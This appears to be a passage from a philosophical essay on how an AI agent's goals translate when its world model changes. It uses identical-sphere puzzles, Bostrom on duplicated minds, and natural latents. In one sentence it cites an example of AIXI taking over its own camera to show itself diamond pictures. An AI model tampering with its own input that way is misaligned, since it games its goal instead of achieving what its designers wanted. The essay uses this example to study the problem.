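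*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) has a definition that makes it easy to see how wide the choice is. It represents an ontology as a function that gives each possible course of events a list of features, with a number for how strongly each is present. A linear ontology translation recovers one list from the other by multiplying and adding. Let $x$ and $y$ be how polished this sphere and that sphere are. To recover the single sphere's polish we need

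$$\Psi(x,y)=ax+by,\qquad\text{with }\Psi(x,x)=x,$$

and any two weights that add up to 1 will do. With $a=1$ the agent cares only about this sphere, with $a=\tfrac12$ it cares equally about both, and with $a=0$ it cares only about the sphere it has never seen. If the spheres always match, all of these translations are correct.

De Blanc's procedure would choose among them on grounds unrelated to why anyone wanted a polished sphere. If the agent's sensor reports only the sphere beside it, the sensor terms favour counting a mixed state as "polished" when that sphere is the polished one, so the goal becomes "this one polished". If the agent also has a reading for "the spheres differ", the old model assigns that reading zero probability in every state. The mismatch is then infinite for every map, so the totals can't rank the maps.

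The choice makes no practical difference in a universe where the spheres never differ, but it matters to a lone agent who can polish one and leave the other.

Switching models and then switching back can also damage an agent's goal. Suppose an agent wants both spheres polished, comes to believe there is only one, and later believes in two again. If it translates its current goal at each switch, it may end up wanting only this sphere polished. An agent that wanted one sphere polished and the other rusty ends up with no preference at all, because translating its goal into the one-sphere model gives every outcome the same utility, and no later translation can recover the original preference. Both agents would do better to keep their original utility functions and translate from those.

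### When no evidence can settle the number

De Blanc expected an agent to usually believe in many models to some degree, with a translated goal for each. Evidence normally reduces this kind of uncertainty, but it can't here if every observer has a twin who never differs. Suppose the agent faces this uncertainty and gives the two-sphere model a credence of $p$. If it polishes its sphere, either it has polished the only sphere or its twin has polished the other one too.

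By Bayes' rule, evidence changes $p$ only if one model made that evidence more likely than the other did. Here they never do:

$$P(\text{two}\mid E)=\frac{p\,P(E\mid\text{two})}{p\,P(E\mid\text{two})+(1-p)\,P(E\mid\text{one})}=p.$$

Whether this matters depends on the goal. In each row of the table, doing nothing has a utility of 0.

| Utility of polishing | With one sphere | With two | Expected utility | Polish? |
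|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of polished spheres | 1 | 2 | $1+p$ | Always |
| The number, minus 1.5 for each agent that polishes | −0.5 | −1 | $-(1+p)/2$ | Never |
| The number, minus 1.5 for polishing at all | −0.5 | 0.5 | $p-0.5$ | Only if $p>0.5$ |
| Share of spheres polished, minus 0.6 for polishing at all | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Always |

If utility is a plain count of polished spheres, a method of polishing that works with probability $q$ has expected utility $(1+p)q$, so the best method is the same for every $p$. More generally, $p$ makes no difference to any choice if the two-sphere utilities are a positive multiple of the one-sphere utilities, with or without a constant added.

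The third row breaks this rule because its benefit doubles with the number of spheres but its cost doesn't. An ordinary cost would double too, since the twin also uses up a cloth. The fixed 1.5 has to be something like a general objection to any polishing happening. An agent with that objection polishes at $p=0.6$ and refrains at $p=0.4$, and no experiment it could perform would help it decide.

The agent's own existence may be an exception. Under the self-indication assumption, you should give more weight to a possibility the more observers it contains who could be you. The two-sphere model has twice as many such observers, so the agent would raise a credence of 0.4 in that model to about 0.57 and would then polish. But the agent would make this adjustment only once, and philosophers disagree about whether to make it.

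The table also assumes that the agent treats its twin's polishing as part of its own choice. An agent might instead count only what its own polishing adds. That would be one polished sphere, at no further cost if the twin was going to polish anyway and at a cost of 1.5 otherwise. Since the twins always act alike, ignoring what the other will do seems perverse, but not everyone agrees.

Translating the utilities instead of counting again gives yet another answer. An agent that started with two spheres gave "both polished" a utility of 0.5. De Blanc's procedure assigns that number to "polished" in the one-sphere model, so the agent polishes regardless of $p$. An agent that started with one sphere gave "polished" a utility of −0.5, which is carried over in the same way, so it never polishes. Translation removes the dependence on $p$, but it hardly seems an improvement, because two agents with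 the same rule and the same beliefs can then act differently forever just because they began with different models.

The problem is worse on Hacking's view, as Adams reads him. If both descriptions are correct, $p$ isn't a credence in any fact, and nothing makes it right or wrong for the agent in the third row to polish. Hacking could reply that nobody should have a goal like this agent's.

### Two brains in pain

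That reply would be easier to agree with if the goal were always about polish. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how many experiences two brains produce if they are in exactly the same conscious state, alike down to the last atom. He calls the view that there are two experiences "Duplication" and the view that there is only one "Unification". Nobody in this debate doubts that there are two brains.

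Bostrom defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the copying would not be wrong, at least not for that reason. And if the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain very probably occurs somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nothing we did could cause any pain or pleasure.

Another argument is that unification would undermine our reason to trust measurements. In a universe that large, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 K even if it is really 2.7 K. We can still trust a reading of 2.7 K because far more observers get the right reading than the wrong one. Unification would count each exact kind of experience once, however many brains had it, so this majority would disappear. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing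 experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop two minutes later.

These are strong arguments, but they don't show that Black's universe contains two spheres. Bostrom starts with two brains, and ordinary copies have different surroundings, so even Leibniz could count them as two. But if there is a person in pain on each sphere, K has two brains and L has one. If Bostrom is right about experiences, K must also have twice as much pain as L, so the dispute about the number of spheres affects a goal about pain. Under unification, which Bostrom argues against, both models would have one pain and the dispute wouldn't affect the goal.

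Bostrom's account of when one mind becomes two also fits K. Suppose a computer runs a conscious program, and someone splits every wire lengthwise until there are two computers. Bostrom holds that one mind becomes two when insulation is placed between the halves, because from then on each half *could* respond to different inputs. The twins in K could likewise respond differently to different spheres. But in L, facts about what would happen already depend on the description, and this fact would too.

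Bostrom adds that if the insulation is imperfect, there can be a fractional number of experiences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists such cases among the challenges to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious. Anyone who accepts these cases must allow counts between one and two, and one and a half experiences would then exactly balance an objection worth 1.5.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises similar questions about AI, such as whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and which of two copies counts as the original. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting individuals, but mentions that cloning and forking make this hard. Its alternative is to measure the amount of computation, which avoids questions of identity but leaves us to decide what the numbers mean. AI instances are easier to tell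 apart than the spheres, since they usually differ in their conversations or hardware. Measuring amounts wouldn't help with the spheres, because the two-sphere model has twice the iron of the one-sphere model and, with a person on each sphere, twice the computation.

### Wanting only what both models contain

An agent could avoid these problems by having only goals that give the same result in both models, such as goals about sensory input. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a study of agents who revise their beliefs about what causes what, does something similar by making utility a variable in the agent's model. The paper also suggests, though it doesn't rely on this, that an agent can always observe its own utility. That would rule out the goal in the third row. The agent observes the same things whether there is one sphere or two, so a utility it can always observe can't depend on the number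 of spheres.

We don't have to restrict the goal to what the agent senses. *Ontology identification* points out that if AIXI's goal is to see pictures of diamonds, it will take over its camera and show itself pictures. A goal about the *share* of spheres that are polished is about the spheres themselves, and that share is the same in both models whenever the spheres match. This is also true of a goal about iron per cubic mile.

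But shares are a poor guide when the amount matters. If everyone in the universe is in pain, adding an exact copy of the universe leaves the share of people in pain unchanged, but Bostrom would say it doubles the amount of pain. As the first row of the table shows, an agent can care about totals and still choose consistently, so there is no need to forbid every goal that mentions a number. The inconsistency comes from weighing a quantity that doubles against one that doesn't.

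### Asking what the goal was for

People usually deal with an unforeseen case by asking why they had the original goal. If the agent's designers wanted a polished sphere as a mirror for signalling, either sphere will do, and "at least one polished" is the right translation. If they wanted to honour someone buried under the agent's feet, only this sphere will do. If they hated rust, they will want both polished.

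This seems the best way to handle a split, because it relies on the only thing that could make one answer better than another. *Ontology identification* makes the same point about diamonds. An agent that learns about nuclei can redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. It then has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old definition didn't cover this, and physics doesn't determine what anyone should value. The essay compares this to our uncertainty about whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we learn that minds have parts and chimpanzees have some of them.

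Purposes have limits too, because the designers may have had none that distinguishes the cases, or may have stated theirs in terms that the new model also lacks. The agent could ask them, but it may be unable to find anything in its new model that corresponds to "the designers". That problem is less serious in the sphere case. If there are two exactly similar teams of designers, they will give the same answer, so it doesn't matter which team the agent asks.

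Knowing the designers' purpose also doesn't help when the goal depends on the number of spheres and that number is unknowable. If the designers want polishing only if there are two spheres, the agent won't know whether to polish, even if they explain this clearly.

### Keeping a record

The agent could store how it came to have the goal, as in "the sphere I was standing on when I started", instead of a description of its sphere. *Ontology identification* considers a similar approach, tying the goal to "the causes of pictures of diamonds", which an agent could look for in any model that represents causes.

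A record of where the agent was standing works well for splitting, because the agent can use it to find the sphere it cares about. Its twin has the same record and uses it to find the other sphere. But the words of the record fit both spheres equally, so the agent has to read "I" as meaning itself. Someone outside the universe who was given the record could not tell which sphere it referred to, just as B could not tell which sphere "a" named.

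When the new model merges two spheres into one, a record at least lets the agent see what has gone wrong. Suppose the agent wanted this sphere polished and that one rusty, and recorded one as "where I started" and the other as "where I arrived after two miles". In the new model, both records refer to the same sphere. The agent then knows that its goal requires one sphere to be both polished and rusty, and can check whether any of the purpose behind that goal still applies.

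Records of causes raise a separate difficulty because a picture of a sphere has many causes, including the camera and whoever pointed it, and someone has to say which one the goal is about. If the agent knows its spheres only from their joint gravity, both cause every reading, so the record doesn't distinguish between them.

### Concepts that every good model contains

It would be better to choose concepts from the start that no change of model could take away. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is possible. Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains them with hidden variables, and the hidden variables may be completely different. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variables determine hers, whatever they are. She can have it if and only if her variable $\Lambda$ meets two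 conditions:

- Mediation: once you know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: you can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. They assume that Bob's variables also satisfy mediation, so that these variables explain everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. This includes the value of $\Lambda$, since each observation reveals it by itself, so Bob's variables must contain $\Lambda$. Alice can't guarantee this with a weaker condition, because Bob could use $X_1$ as his hidden variable. That choice satisfies mediation, because once you know $X_1$, learning it again tells you nothing. $X_1$ must then determine Alice's variable. Bob could have used $X_2$ instead, so $X_2$ must determine it as well.

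The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer as the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits.

Temperature is another example, which helps de Blanc's first agent. In a gas at equilibrium, you can measure the temperature from any fair-sized portion, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one portion by examining another. A quantum model that explains the same measurements must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if the model has no atoms, but the agent still has to find it.

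The theorem applies to some features of the spheres but not others. Let $X_1$ be what an observer sees here and $X_2$ what she sees after two miles, in a universe where the spheres always match. Being polished or rusty is a natural latent, since either look reveals it and nothing else connects the two looks. A goal of seeing to it that spheres are polished is therefore safe to carry between models. The *number* of spheres is as far from a natural latent as it could be, because neither look gives any evidence about it. An agent with even credence in one and two starts with one bit of uncertainty and still has all of it after looking. Bob might have no variable from which Alice could recover the number. The same is true of which sphere is Castor.

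The goal "this one polished" is an intermediate case. If the two spheres rust independently, you learn nothing about this sphere by looking at the other, so this sphere's condition is not a natural latent over one look at each. It is a natural latent over two looks at this sphere, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. But Alice and Bob must first agree on how to divide up their observations, which here means agreeing that both looks were at the same sphere. K and L can agree on that if the observer stays put, but not if the observer walks two miles between looks.

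Natural latents don't always exist, and most models contain many concepts at once. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to such models. As *Condensation and relevance* explains, the hope is still that agents who agree on some observations, such as instrument readings, will also share abstract concepts. *Research directions in condensation* describes conditions under which the concepts of two models correspond one to one. Under weaker conditions, a small group of concepts in one model determines each concept in the other. For example, two people who divide a random walk at different points may have no variables in common, but a few of one person's variables will nearly determine any one of the other's.

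The looser kind of match sounds ideal for two models that count differently. The two-sphere model has a variable for Castor's condition and another for Pollux's, while the one-sphere model has a single variable. If the spheres always match, each of the three determines the other two, so nothing is lost in translation. But that is also why the match can't preserve a count. A second sphere that always agrees with the first adds no information,

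$$H(\text{Castor},\text{Pollux})=H(\text{Castor}),$$

where $H$ measures how much there is to learn. An agent that cares whether there is one pain or two cares about something that this measure gives no weight.
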